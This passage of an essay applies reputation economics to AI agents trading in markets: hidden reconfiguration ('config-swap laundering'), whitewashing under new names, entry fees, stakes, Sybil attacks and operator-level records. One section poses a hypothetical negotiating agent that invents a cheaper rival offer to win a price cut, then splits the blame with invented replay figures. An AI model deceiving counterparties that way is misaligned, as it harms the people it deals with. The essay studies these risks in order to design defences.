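| 0.01 | 0.985 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.866 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.687 | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.593 | 6.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.511 | 1.2 |

In the table, trust falls steadily as the chance of replacement rises, but the penalty for a bad result rises and then falls. When replacement is very unlikely, customers have already made up their minds about the seller and ignore one bad result. When it is very likely, they ignore a bad result because the seller that produced it has probably been replaced. In between, they take a bad result as a sign that the seller may have changed for the worse, so a competent seller has to keep showing that it hasn't.

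The model doesn't fit AI agents exactly. When a firm in the model leaves, it no longer has any stake in later prices, which weakens its incentive to make an effort. An operator that swaps a configuration keeps the name, so it bears the whole penalty. The "effort" would be the operator's work of testing, monitoring and repairing its agent.

Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, work out how much reputation a patient player can keep in the long run. Their long-lived player may be free or committed, and partners may see its conduct imperfectly. After every period there is a fixed chance $L$ that a new player takes over unseen, with a type drawn from the original distribution. They derive a minimum equilibrium payoff for the free player that holds after any history, however bad. It equals the full commitment payoff when the following quantity is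 zero, and weakens as the quantity grows:

$$-(1-\delta)\ln(L\mu) - \ln(1-L)$$

Here $\delta$ is the discount factor and $\mu$ is the chance that a newcomer is the committed type. The first term reflects how long it takes to convince sceptical partners, and the second reflects the disruption that replacement causes. Because a newcomer may always have just arrived, partners' belief that they face the committed type can't fall below $L\mu$, which prevents the loss of reputation that Cripps and colleagues found. With $\delta = 0.99$ and $\mu = 0.01$, the quantity is 0.17 at $L = 0.1$, 0.10 at $L = 0.01$ and 0.18 at $L$ equal to one in a million, so here too the guarantee is best when the chance of change is small but not tiny.

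The guarantee approaches the full commitment payoff when deals are very frequent, because discounting and the chance of replacement between deals both become tiny. Agents that close hundreds of deals a day come much closer to this condition than most human businesses do.

### Choosing when to change

All of these models assume that replacement happens at random, not at a time someone chooses. A long clean record is good evidence that random changes for the worse are very rare for that seller. If $L$ were 0.1 and half the replacements were opportunists, the chance of 500 deliveries in a row would be less than one in ten billion. A sensible buyer who saw such a record would therefore raise the ceiling.

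That inference fails if the operator chooses when to change the agent. An operator may have kept its agent reliable for 500 deals in order to exploit that record on the 501st. Hu and colleagues use the term "config-swap laundering" for silently changing an agent while its name keeps its record. They mention ERC-8004, an Ethereum scheme for agent identity and reputation, as a system that allows this. It ties an agent's identity to a crypto wallet address, so the ratings stay in place when the operator changes what runs behind it. They also describe "speed washing", in which an agent completes many low-stakes deals at machine speed and then exploits the resulting record in a single high-value deal. They argue that a human fraudster might need months to build such a record, while an agent could do it in hours.

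Suppose cheating on a prepaid order of size $S$ earns the operator about $S$, while honest trading under the same name is worth $V$ in future profit. $V$ depends partly on how easily the operator could start again under another name. An unscrupulous operator keeps the reliable configuration while orders are smaller than $V$ and swaps it when a larger one arrives. For this operator, $L$ is close to 0 on small orders and close to 1 on large ones, so a buyer who estimated $L$ from small orders would greatly underestimate it for large ones.

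More small deals don't help a buyer predict whether an operator will deliver a large order. Suppose 20 percent of operators are switchers, who deliver every small order but then reconfigure the agent and fail to deliver a large one. Honest operators also deliver every small order, so by Bayes' rule these deliveries don't change the probability that an operator is a switcher. After 500 small deliveries, that probability is still 20 percent. The buyer can be nearly certain of getting another small order, but has only an 80 percent chance of getting a large one, the same as with no record.

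A perfect record might even count slightly against a seller. If an honest operator's agent makes an innocent mistake once in 500 deals on average, only about 37 percent of honest sellers would reach 500 deals without a failure. A switcher preparing one big theft might avoid such mistakes by paying someone to check every small job by hand. If 5 percent of all sellers were switchers and all of them kept perfect records this way, they would make up about 12.5 percent of the sellers with perfect records. They would probably be even more common among those seeking large orders with payment in advance.

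Counting every deal equally hides how much money buyers lost. If a seller delivers 500 orders at 20 dollars each and then keeps 50,000 dollars for an order it never fills, it has satisfied 99.8 percent of its customers but delivered only 17 percent of what they paid for. Weighting ratings by deal size would help, and so would looking only at a seller's record on orders of similar size. Either method forces a switcher to do honest work on a larger scale before it can cheat, which costs more, although that work also brings in income. A buyer can also split a large order into instalments so that the operator never holds a prepayment bigger than $V$, but many jobs don't divide neatly.

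An operator can make an agent treat large orders differently from small ones without reconfiguring it between them, because a system prompt can contain a rule that applies only to orders above 10,000 dollars. Proof that nobody had altered the agent would be accurate but wouldn't protect the buyer. Even an honest operator has a milder version of this problem, since some of the models Han and colleagues tested cooperated much more or less often when only the size of the payoffs changed.

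Discounting old ratings can also let a seller rebuild a good record and exploit it again. In a model by Liu and Skrzypacz, summarised in Mailath and Samuelson's survey, buyers see only a seller's last $K$ actions. In the equilibria they examine, a seller that is free to cheat completes $K$ honest deals in a row, cheats immediately, and then mixes honest and dishonest deals until it has another run of $K$ honest deals to exploit. Discounting at $L = 0.1$ gives buyers a similarly short memory.

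In a model by Phelan that the survey also covers, the agent behind a seller's name can change at random. Buyers can't permanently boycott a seller that has cheated, because its next honest deal makes them suspect that someone better has taken over. The seller builds trust gradually, loses it all at an unpredictable moment, and then starts again.

An old rating, good or bad, is weak evidence about the configuration running today. But a bad rating on a large order after a long run of small successes is evidence about the operator, who may still be there after the agent has changed. Buyers therefore have reason to treat good and bad ratings differently. A reputation system could let ordinary quality ratings fade quickly while keeping proven fraud on the record for years.

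### The trade in business names

Human businesses offer a close precedent for records that outlast whoever earned them, because owners can sell a firm along with its name. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is a name that summarises past performance, where customers can't see when a name is sold. In the model, there is always an active market for names, and there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good names.

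Good names end up with a mixture of good and bad owners. Roughly, this is because if only good sellers bought good names, customers would trust every good name and pay high prices for whatever its new owner sold. An incompetent buyer would collect those high prices too, at least until its first failures, and so would also be willing to pay for the name. Good names still have value despite this mixture. In the later model of *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis 2001), reputations and the prices of names rise after a success and fall after a failure, even though better sellers still can't separate themselves through the names they buy. In *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, competent newcomers most want average reputations, which leave them room to improve.

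Most of this also applies when an operator reconfigures an agent and customers can't see the change. The ratings stay with the name, and an operator with a bad agent has at least as much use for a good record as one with a good agent. The analogy becomes literal if operators sell agent accounts or wallets with their ratings attached. A customer should then expect names with good records to have a mixture of good and bad agents behind them, and should trust such a name somewhat less than its history alone would suggest.

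Economists disagree about how well the right to sell a name improves conduct. A restaurant owner in the last week of business would have a reason to keep cooking well if she could sell the restaurant's name. Filipovich (2000) tested this idea in several model economies with a finite number of generations and found that trade in names did not improve the quality sold and could lower it. *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation* (Marvel and Ye, 2008) finds that high-quality sellers are more likely to be able to sell their trademarks when they retire, but that the trade threatens to reduce what they earn from their reputations while they work.

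Letting clients see when names are sold can reduce the total gains from trade, according to *Tadelis (2001)*, an online summary of another paper by Tadelis, on the market for names as an incentive. Deb (2012), in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, is more optimistic. In her model, customers still trust a reputable name after watching it change hands, and competent firms can set themselves apart by buying one. This suggests that an operator could announce a new model without necessarily losing the value of its record. But buying a name can set competent firms apart only if incompetent ones find the purchase less worthwhile. An operator that upgrades its own agent makes no such purchase, so its customers would need some other reason to believe that the new configuration is as good as the old one.

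Buying a business name and reconfiguring an AI agent differ most in cost. Someone who wants to exploit a good business name must first pay its owner roughly what the name is worth, which discourages anyone who plans to cheat only once or twice. An operator that already has a good record doesn't have to buy one, and can exploit it by editing the text file that configures its agent.

How quickly agents change matters almost as much. *Entrants' Reputation and Industry Dynamics* cites research in which about 8 percent of residential plumbing firms in Illinois changed their names within a year, compared with about 0.5 percent a year among companies listed on US stock exchanges. Name changes are not hidden changes of owner, but they give an idea of how often businesses remake themselves. If a plumber who does 400 jobs a year had an 8 percent chance each year of secretly selling the business, $L$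 would be 0.0002 per job and the ceiling on trust would be about 0.9998.

Reconfiguring an agent differs from selling a business because the operator can change the agent between two messages and reverse the change once the money arrives. The operator can also run several configurations under one name at the same time, sending small customers to a careful one and large customers to another. The small customers would then keep leaving accurate five-star reviews of an agent that the large customers never use.

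## What happens when a bad record can be dropped for a new name?

Suppose the selling agent takes 50,000 dollars for a large order, delivers nothing and gets a bad review. Its operator can whitewash that record by running the same agent under a new name. Buyers can respond by distrusting any seller without a history, but honest newcomers have no history either. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much distrust a market needs and what is lost as a result. They wrote about auction sites and online support groups, but their model doesn't depend on what sort of player is behind a name.

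### A market where new names are free

In each period, the market pairs its players at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, but each defection lowers the pair's combined payoff by 1. After each period, a fraction $\alpha$ of the players leaves for good and the same number of newcomers arrives, so the average player stays for $1/\alpha$ periods. Everyone can see the full history of every name. But a player can take a new name for free before any period, and nobody can then tell that player from a real newcomer.

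If names were fixed, players could cooperate with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous period. A player who cheated would gain 1 now and lose 2 in the next period, if it was still playing. For small $\alpha$ the expected loss is larger than the gain, so everyone cooperates and the average payoff is 1.

This arrangement fails when players can change names at will, because it punishes only known defectors. A player can cheat in every period, take a new name each time, and avoid punishment because partners cooperate with newcomers.

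The whole market could instead stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats. A cheater can't escape that by changing names, so in theory everyone cooperates. But Friedman and Resnick add a small probability $\varepsilon$ that a player does the opposite of what it intended, and the same probability that it loses its name by accident. A single slip then ends all cooperation, and the long-run average payoff is 0. Temporary punishments don't help in a large market, because somebody slips in almost every period. A few malicious players would do the same damage. This problem matters for AI agents because a market of them would probably have many slips.

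### Paying your dues

Cooperation can survive small errors if newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates when it meets an established player, but the established player defects against it with probability $q$. Players of equal standing cooperate with each other. A player that breaks these rules does best to start again under a new name, which means paying dues again.

The dues must be just high enough to make cheating pointless. Take a very large market where errors are vanishingly rare. A player that cheats gains 1, and with probability $1-\alpha$ it is still there in the next period, now as a newcomer. With probability $1-\alpha$ it then meets an established player and loses 2 if that player collects dues. With probability $\alpha$ it meets another newcomer, and loses the 1 it could have gained by collecting dues itself. Cheating stops paying when

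$$(1-\alpha)\,q\,\big[\,2(1-\alpha)+\alpha\,\big] = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)}$$

The only deliberate defections are now by established players against newcomers. A randomly chosen player is established and facing a newcomer with probability $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, and each defection wastes 1, so the average payoff is

$$1 - \alpha(1-\alpha)\,q = 1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

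| Exit rate $\alpha$ | Average stay (periods) | Meetings with newcomers in which dues are demanded | Average payoff per period | Newcomer's average payoff in its first period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 51% | 0.995 | −0.005 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 58% | 0.947 | −0.053 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 76% | 0.857 | −0.143 |

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does appreciably better if $\alpha$ is below 0.3. For any average payoff above $1-\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, no equilibrium reaches that payoff once errors are rare enough and the market is large enough that many errors still occur in every period. With fixed names, the corresponding limit is 1.

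The proof has two main steps. First, an established player must expect to do enough better than a newcomer that it won't cheat and come back under a new name. Second, mistreating newcomers only after periods with an unusual amount of cheating would be kinder but would deter almost nobody, because in a large market with errors, one player's decision to cheat barely changes the total number of defections.

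The other step is to find the least wasteful way to create this margin, which is for established players to take from newcomers. Part of what a newcomer loses then goes to an established player instead of being wasted. In this model, starting untested agents on very small deals is therefore less efficient than letting them do full-sized work at a low price. Friedman and Resnick point out that new sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices. Traders of Magic game cards expect newcomers to send their cards first.

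All the players in this model are equally able and equally selfish, so dues serve only to discipline them. Buyers who want to predict a seller's conduct have a separate reason to distrust new names. Suppose a market has 1,000 sellers, each making one deal per round. Of these, 950 are honest and keep a name for 100 deals on average, while the other 50 cheat on every deal and re-register after each one. In each round, honest sellers register about 9.5 new names and cheats register 50, so the cheats, who are 5 percent of sellers, hold about 84 percent of the new names.

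### What short-lived agents cost honest newcomers

Over its whole stay, a player loses an average of $1/(2-\alpha)$ to the dues system. For the three exit rates in the table, this is between 0.50 and 0.57, or roughly half the value of one cooperative deal. The loss would be minor for a seller with hundreds of deals ahead of it, but an operator that registers a new name for every small project would incur it each time.

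The burden also falls unevenly, which the average does not show. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a newcomer earns slightly less than 0 in its first period, compared with 1 in a market with fixed names. After that it earns about 1.06 per period, because it collects dues from others. It needs 18 further periods to recover what it paid, and only about 15 percent of newcomers stay that long, so the honest players who leave early mostly subsidise the ones who stay.

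The theorem requires an average stay of more than about 3.3 periods, so it doesn't cover an agent created for a single job. The formula also puts $q$ above 100 percent once $\alpha$ is above 0.38, so for shorter stays even cheating every newcomer in its first period wouldn't deter anyone. An honest operator could avoid most of the dues by keeping one name for a long series of short-lived agents, but then the record would describe agents that no longer exist, and customers would have to discount old ratings.

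File-sharing networks had a similar problem with users who downloaded files without offering any. *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and Chuang, 2006) models users who each have a private willingness to contribute and compare it with the current burden of contributing. The network can give free-riders worse service, but whitewashers, who return under new names, escape this penalty unless the network gives every newcomer worse service too. *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues) lists both free identities and high turnover among the difficulties of such networks. In Friedman and Resnick's formula, these two problems compound each other, because free identities make dues necessary and turnover determines how many honest users owe them.

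### What people do when they can erase their ratings

In Friedman and Resnick's equilibrium, players start again under a new name only after an accident, because they don't benefit from cheating deliberately. But *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems* (Wibral, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment with 288 students in which people did cheat and then change names. Each buyer had 10 units of money and could send any part of it to a seller. The experimenter tripled the amount, and the seller decided how much to return. The buyer then gave a positive, neutral or negative rating. The students played 20 rounds with changing partners. In one version, sellers kept their ratings throughout. In another, they could erase them for free before the next buyer looked. A third version had no ratings. New participants joined during each session, so a blank profile could belong to a real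 newcomer.

Buyers sent significantly less money when sellers could erase their ratings, and sellers returned a significantly smaller share of it. Buyers placed especially little trust in sellers with blank profiles. They still profited on average from sending money. Sellers were probably more trustworthy than in the version without ratings, though Wibral calls the evidence for this only suggestive.

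Sellers who could erase their ratings seemed to divide into two groups. Some kept one identity and treated buyers well, while others exploited buyers and changed identity several times. The exploiters earned more than the sellers who shared more equally, which didn't happen when ratings were permanent. So buyers distrusted newcomers enough to hurt the honest ones, but not enough to make cheating unprofitable. Students playing for an hour may be worse at judging how much to distrust newcomers than buyers with years of experience in a market. In a field experiment that Wibral describes, eBay buyers paid 8 percent more for vintage postcards from an established seller than from accounts with little or no history.

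Software could impose dues on newcomers more consistently than people do, but current language models may not do so by default. The agents that Tewolde and colleagues tested cooperated more with partners who had no history than with partners who had just cooperated. If buyers in a market behaved this way, a seller would benefit from dropping even a good record for a new name.

### Entry fees and stakes

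A marketplace can replace dues with an explicit fee for each new name. If the fee is high enough, buyers can trust newcomers from their first deal, because anyone who cheats and returns has to pay again. The marketplace can share the money among its existing members, so the fee needn't waste anything. But members who leave early won't get their fee back, and others may stay just to collect their share. If the marketplace keeps the money or gives it to charity, some honest players won't join.

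Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with players who differ in wealth. Suppose that $\alpha$, the chance that a player leaves, is 0.1, and that wealthy players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. A wealthy player who cheats gains 1 and has a 90 percent chance of staying and paying the fee again, so the fee must be at least 111 to deter cheating. But a poor player can expect at most 10 from its entire time in the market, so it would never pay 111 to enter.

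Among AI agents, differences in deal size would matter at least as much. A registration fee alone would have to be about $50,000 to deter an operator from stealing $50,000 and re-registering, and nobody who wants to sell $20 jobs would pay that.

A stake is money that the seller deposits in advance and forfeits on proven misconduct. An honest seller gets it back, so it loses only what the money could have earned elsewhere. At 5 percent interest a year, locking up 50,000 dollars for a month costs about 208 dollars. The marketplace can also match the stake to the size of each order and return it when the customer has checked the work. But somebody has to decide whether misconduct occurred, and if that judge makes mistakes or takes bribes, an honest seller could lose its whole stake. Friedman and Resnick preferred fees partly because fees don't require a central authority, which internet users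 often distrust.

### When a good record makes fraud more tempting

In Friedman and Resnick's model, every deal is the same size, but in practice a seller with a better record usually gets more business and so has more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this for a single seller. The seller's record has a level (how good its ratings are) and a maturity (how much evidence supports them). Both range from 0 to 1, and together they determine how much business customers entrust to the seller in each period.

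The seller can work honestly and earn a fee $f$ per dollar of business. If it does, it also chooses how much effort to put into quality, which costs money now but improves its ratings later. Or it can steal a share $x$ of the money it is currently handling. In the main version of the model, it then restarts with an almost empty record and pays a fixed restart cost, which covers setting up again and winning back customers.

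Improving the record raises both the income the seller would give up by stealing and the amount it could steal. If records change slowly and there is no stake, a better record makes fraud more tempting when

$$x > \frac{f}{1-\delta}$$

and less tempting when $x$ is below this value. Here $\delta$ is the discount factor, so the right-hand side is what the seller would earn in fees, valued today, if it handled one dollar of business in every period forever.

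Gatta and colleagues mostly use a fee of 0.06 and let the seller steal 0.7 of its current business. With $\delta = 0.95$, the fees are worth 1.2 per dollar of business, which is more than the seller can steal, so a better record encourages honesty. With $\delta = 0.9$, they are worth 0.6, which is less than it can steal, so a better record encourages theft. The restart cost in these examples is 5 percent of the most business a seller can have in one period. Their formula for the limit where records hardly change implies that a seller with $\delta = 0.9$ stays honest while it has less than about 45 percent of the maximum business and steals above that. If locking up a dollar costs 0.03 per period, a stake of about 8 percent of the seller's current business removes the temptation at every size. When they solve the full model with slowly changing records, some stake in the range they try, which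 goes up to 30 percent, also eliminates fraud.

These numbers probably make fraud look less attractive than it is. The model subtracts the restart cost from every thief's gain, but an operator could take the money and never return. In the same limit, that operator would make 0.7 per dollar from theft and 0.6 from honest work, so it would steal at any size. Permanent names wouldn't stop it, since it doesn't want another name. A stake would, because the operator loses it whether or not it comes back, but the stake would have to be about 14 percent. The model also limits theft to a share of one period's business. A seller that could collect prepayments for ten periods before the first complaint appeared could steal much more.

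However, Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger stake never increases the effort that always-honest sellers put into quality, and may reduce it. Extra business is worth less to a seller that has to lock up more money to get it, so the good ratings that bring in business are worth less too. Gatta and colleagues recommend setting the stake only as high as needed to prevent fraud.

Gatta and colleagues also consider a thief that keeps its old name and accepts a bad rating. In their simulations, theft is generally profitable in more situations when thieves can do this than when they have to start over, because they keep their long history. A seller with 500 good ratings may prefer one bad review to a blank profile. If a marketplace makes new names hard to get but simply averages a proven fraud into the old record, it blocks the option that such a seller was less likely to use.

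### One unreplaceable name per person

Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is a pseudonym that its owner can't replace. An intermediary issues each person at most one special identifier for each "arena", such as an auction site or a group of related forums. Players cooperate with anyone who holds such an identifier and has behaved well, and defect against anyone who uses an ordinary name. Honest people then have a strong incentive to take the special identifier, and other players can trust them from the start. The best stable payoff returns to 1, without a fee that keeps poorer players out.

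The intermediary doesn't need to know which pseudonym belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain the method, a blind signature, with an envelope and carbon paper. You write your new pseudonym on a letter, seal it in an envelope with the carbon paper, and sign the outside with your real name. The intermediary checks your signature, confirms that you haven't had a pseudonym in this arena before, and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, so you have a certified pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen. In practice, cryptographic keys replace the paper.

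People could still cheat by borrowing someone else's real identity, though most people would be reluctant to lend theirs. In a larger arena, a bad record follows its owner to more places, but observers can also link activities that the owner wants to keep separate. Brennan and Pettit (2004) argue in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet* that good reputations in different fields strengthen one another, so people have a reason to combine them under one name. An honest operator might therefore welcome a large arena, while a less honest one would want many small ones.

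The argument so far assumes that each person is only one player. But an operator can run thousands of agents, and copying an agent is nearly free, so an intermediary can't sensibly promise one name per agent. It would have to limit names per person or company and treat all of an operator's agents as sharing one pseudonym. Even that limit is hard to enforce if one person can own many shell companies.

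In Friedman and Resnick's game, a shared pseudonym strongly discourages an operator from cheating occasionally but adds no protection against cheating in every deal at once. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agents, and other players punish all of them in the next period if any one cheats. If the operator cheats in a single deal, it gains 1 and loses about 2,000, so it has far more reason not to cheat than a player with one agent. If it cheats in all 1,000 deals at once, it gains 1,000 and loses about 2,000, which is the same ratio that a player with one agent faces.

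Punishing every agent for one failure would also be far too harsh. If one deal in 1,000 goes wrong by accident, an operator whose 1,000 agents each make one deal per period has a 63 percent chance of at least one accident in that period. Buyers would have to react to the operator's failure rate instead, which would let the operator hide a few deliberate thefts among the accidents.

Someone would also have to run the intermediary. On an auction site, the site's owner could do it or appoint someone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes marketplaces with agreed rules from open environments, where agents meet through public infrastructure with no central authority. In an open environment, nobody can define the arena or require everyone in it to use the same intermediary. The report lists standards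 for agent identity among the infrastructure gaps that researchers and standards bodies still need to fill.

### Running many names at once

A whitewasher uses one name after another, while in a Sybil attack one party runs many identities at once to manipulate a system that treats them as separate. The selling agent's operator might create 500 buying agents and have each leave its seller a good rating. The seller then wouldn't need to earn a record or pay any dues.

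A better scoring formula can't prevent this if the system gives everyone the same public scores. Cheng and Friedman's *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) models a reputation system as a fixed network of identities linked by their reports about one another, and shows that no symmetric reputation function on such a network is Sybil-proof. A function is symmetric if an identity's score depends only on its position in the pattern of links, not on which identity it is or who is asking. An attacker can copy the whole honest network using fake identities. One of the fakes then has the same position as the best-rated honest seller, so a symmetric function must give both the same score.

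The result assumes that fake identities and fake links are free. A marketplace can change that, for example by accepting ratings only from customers who paid through it. If it takes a 5 percent commission, an operator who fakes 500 sales at 20 dollars each would pay it 500 dollars. That would deter someone who sells small jobs, but not someone planning to steal 50,000 dollars.

Cheng and Friedman also give conditions under which asymmetric functions are Sybil-proof. An asymmetric function can start from the buyer who is asking and trace trust outwards from parties the buyer already trusts. Suppose each link can carry only a limited amount of trust, and an attacker's only link to the honest network can carry 3 units. The attacker can create a thousand fakes behind that link, but none of them can receive more than 3 units from the buyer.

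However, each of the thousand fakes might receive a score of 3 when the buyer checks it separately. If 3 is enough to get an order, the attacker can steal under each of the thousand names and then discard it. To prevent this, the system would also have to limit the total trust that passes through the link over time. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for resisting the most profitable attacks. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) examines the trade-offs in making a reputation system general, free of trusted authorities and Sybil-resistant at once, and describes its own design as Sybil-tolerant.

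Tracing trust from the buyer also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. A new seller that has never dealt with anyone the buyer trusts gets a score of zero, however good its agent is. It still has to pay dues, because it must first win over a few well-connected customers, probably by charging them less or letting them pay after delivery.

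## Should reputation attach to the operator?

The firm that runs the selling agent chose its model, wrote its prompt and collected the 50,000 dollars. If buyers keep a record of the firm instead of the agent, the ratings stay with whoever earned them even after Monday's change of model. Firms also differ in how they decide to reconfigure their agents. Some test a new model before they install it, some don't, and a few change the agent to exploit its good name. A firm that skipped the tests this month will probably skip them next year too, whatever model it uses. So if either has a lasting type, it is more likely to be the operator than the agent.

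An operator also has something to lose, because customers can leave and courts can order it to pay. Even Hu and colleagues, who reject reputation for agents, accept that it works for corporations, because shareholders lose wealth, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs.

A shared record also helps expose the operators described earlier who deliver every small order and steal the first large one. If such an operator runs 40 agents under one name, some of them have probably already handled large orders, and any theft would appear on the shared record.

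### One name over many agents

Umbrella branding is the practice of selling several products under one name. Birger Wernerfelt argued in 1988 that it can work like posting a bond. A firm that puts an established name on a new product risks losing sales of its older products if the new one is bad. A firm that knows its new product is bad may therefore prefer to give it a fresh name. This gives customers some reason to trust a new product with an old name before anyone has tried it. In Luís Cabral's 2000 model, the new product's performance also affects customers' opinion of the firm, and among firms with equally good records, the ones with better products are the ones that extend their names.

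An established operator could attach its reputation to a new agent and spare it most of the disadvantages that newcomers face. If a well-known operator launched an agent under another name, buyers could infer that it didn't want to risk its reputation on that agent.

Whether a shared name keeps every agent honest depends on what else the operator sells under it. Suppose agent $i$ could steal at most $S_i$ at one time, and honest trade through it is worth $V_i$ in future profit. Under separate names, the operator keeps agent $i$ honest if $S_i \leq V_i$. If customers abandon all of an operator's agents when any of them cheats, an operator that is going to cheat should do so with every agent at once. It then stays honest if

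$$\sum_i S_i \leq \sum_i V_i$$

Suppose an operator runs a trading agent that could steal 50,000 dollars but would earn only 20,000 in future profit, and a bookkeeping agent that could steal 10,000 but would earn 60,000. If the agents have separate names, the operator will steal through the trading agent. If they share a name, stealing through both would gain the operator 60,000 and lose it 80,000, so it stays honest. But if the bookkeeping agent's future profit were only 15,000, the operator would gain 60,000 and lose 35,000, so it would steal through both. Under separate names, it would have kept the bookkeeping agent honest. A shared name therefore works best for an operator with a lot of steady business and only a few large opportunities to steal.

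This calculation assumes that customers notice when one agent cheats, but they may not if they see only the operator's average. Suppose an operator has 50 agents that each do 100 deals a month and fail in 1 percent of them. Then one agent starts failing in 11 percent. On that agent's own record, the change is about ten standard errors, which would be hard to miss. On the operator's record, the failure rate rises from 1 to 1.2 percent, which is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. If a success earns five stars and a failure earns one, the operator's average falls from 4.96 to 4.95, and a website that rounds to one decimal place would show 5.0 for both.

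Recording an agent's failures against its operator doesn't always weaken the operator's incentive to prevent them. Suppose an operator runs 50 similar agents and one of them fails. If customers reduce what they pay in proportion to the failure rate, each customer reacts a fiftieth as strongly to the operator's record as to the agent's own, but 50 times as many customers react, so the operator loses the same amount either way. The incentive becomes too weak when customers ignore small changes, as people reading rounded star ratings will.

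### Fair in one market and ruthless in another

An average can also hide differences that the operator created on purpose. An operator's support agent might handle 9,000 refunds a month and satisfy 99 percent of customers, while its negotiating agent makes 1,000 deals with small suppliers and satisfies 60 percent of them. The operator's overall score would be 95.1 percent, so a supplier who relied on it would expect trouble about one time in 20, when the actual rate is two in five. Many human firms also treat shoppers better than suppliers, but they have to hire and train different people for the two jobs, while an operator of agents only has to write two prompts.

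An operator's other agents reveal more about a new one when the operator's agents tend to be alike. If a share $r$ of the variance in agents' conduct lies between operators, even a perfect record of an operator's other agents leaves the remaining $1-r$ unexplained. Nobody seems to have measured $r$ for AI agents.

A sensible system would start from the operator's record and give the agent's own deals more weight as they accumulate. It might treat the operator's 5 percent failure rate as equivalent to 20 deals with one failure. If the negotiating agent then fails in 4 of its first 10 deals, its estimated failure rate is 5 out of 30, or 17 percent. After 40 failures in 100 deals, it is 41 out of 120, or 34 percent. The more alike an operator's past agents have been, the more deals its record should count for. Separate scores for refunds and negotiations would also help, as long as the operator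 can't move an agent with a bad record into a category where it has no ratings.

### Dividing the blame for a lie

So far the operator has been responsible for everything its agents did. But a developer trained the model, and a user told the agent what to do.

Suppose a user asks an agent to hire a venue and adds, "Get the price down, whatever it takes." The operator's prompt includes the line, "Always give the other side a reason to move." The model sometimes invents facts when it negotiates. The agent falsely tells the venue that a rival has offered the same date for 20 percent less. The venue cuts its price and later finds out. Who should get the bad rating?

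If the operator kept full logs, an investigator could replay the negotiation many times and replace each ingredient with a neutral one: a plainer request, a prompt without that line, or another widely used model. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Original ingredients kept | Replays in which the agent lies |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| User's request | 0% |
| Operator's line | 6% |
| Developer's model | 6% |
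| Request and line | 18% |
| Request and model | 12% |
| Line and model | 36% |
| All three | 60% |

Removing the user's request lowers the rate by 24 points, removing the operator's line lowers it by 48, and replacing the model lowers it by 42. These add up to 114, more than the 60 points to be explained, because the ingredients reinforce one another. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids this double counting by adding the ingredients one at a time, in all six possible orders, and averaging what each one contributes. The user's request adds 0 points when it comes first (two orders), 12 when it follows only the operator's line, 6 when it follows only the model, and 24 when it comes last (two orders), for an average of 11. The operator's line averages 26 and the model 23, so the shares are 18 percent for the user, 43 for the operator and 38 for the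 developer.

These shares depend on which replacements the investigator chooses. If the investigator compared the model with one that lies more, the developer's share would shrink or turn negative.

They also measure causes, but blame depends on what each party knew and could have done. The user didn't ask for a lie and couldn't see the prompt. The operator picked the model, knew that customers say things like "whatever it takes", and could have run the same replays before launch. That is a good reason to put the developer's share on the operator's public record as well, and to let the operator seek compensation from the developer, much as a shop takes returns and then complains to the manufacturer. If the user had written, "Tell them you have a cheaper offer," and most models would obey that, the user should get most of the blame.

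An operator therefore needs some way to contest a rating. But the operator keeps the logs and can edit them, and it may have to reveal a customer's private instructions to defend itself. A fault in the model would be easier to spot in records shared by all users of that model.

### Companies that close and reopen

Whitewashing is harder when the record is attached to a company rather than an agent's name, but it is still possible. American regulators use the term "chameleon carriers" for trucking firms that close and register again under new names to escape fines or a poor safety record. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office reported that 18 percent of new applicants with signs of being chameleon carriers were later involved in severe crashes, compared with 6 percent of other new applicants. This suggests that some firms shed their records this way, and that those records would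 have helped predict their later safety. Matching new registrations with old ones can also identify a riskier group, although most of the firms in that group had no severe crash.

Unlike trucking firms, most operators of AI agents don't have to register with a safety regulator. A company can also conceal who owns it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that many US states let people form a limited liability company without disclosing its owners, and that current federal rules exempt companies created in the United States from reporting their owners.

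The record could follow the people who control a company. Since 2021, Australia has given company directors a permanent identification number, partly to catch people who abandon one company's debts and carry on through another. A dishonest operator can still recruit someone else as the nominal director. A permanent record is also hard on honest founders whose company failed, so it would make sense to carry over proven fraud but not ordinary bankruptcy or mediocre ratings.

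Operator-level records would also favour large firms. A large operator can launch its thousandth agent with the reputation earned by the other 999. Someone running a single agent from home starts with no record, takes much longer to build one, and may have to reveal their legal name to do so. Some people have good reasons to withhold their name and others want to avoid responsibility, but outsiders cannot tell which is which.

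### An agent with no known operator

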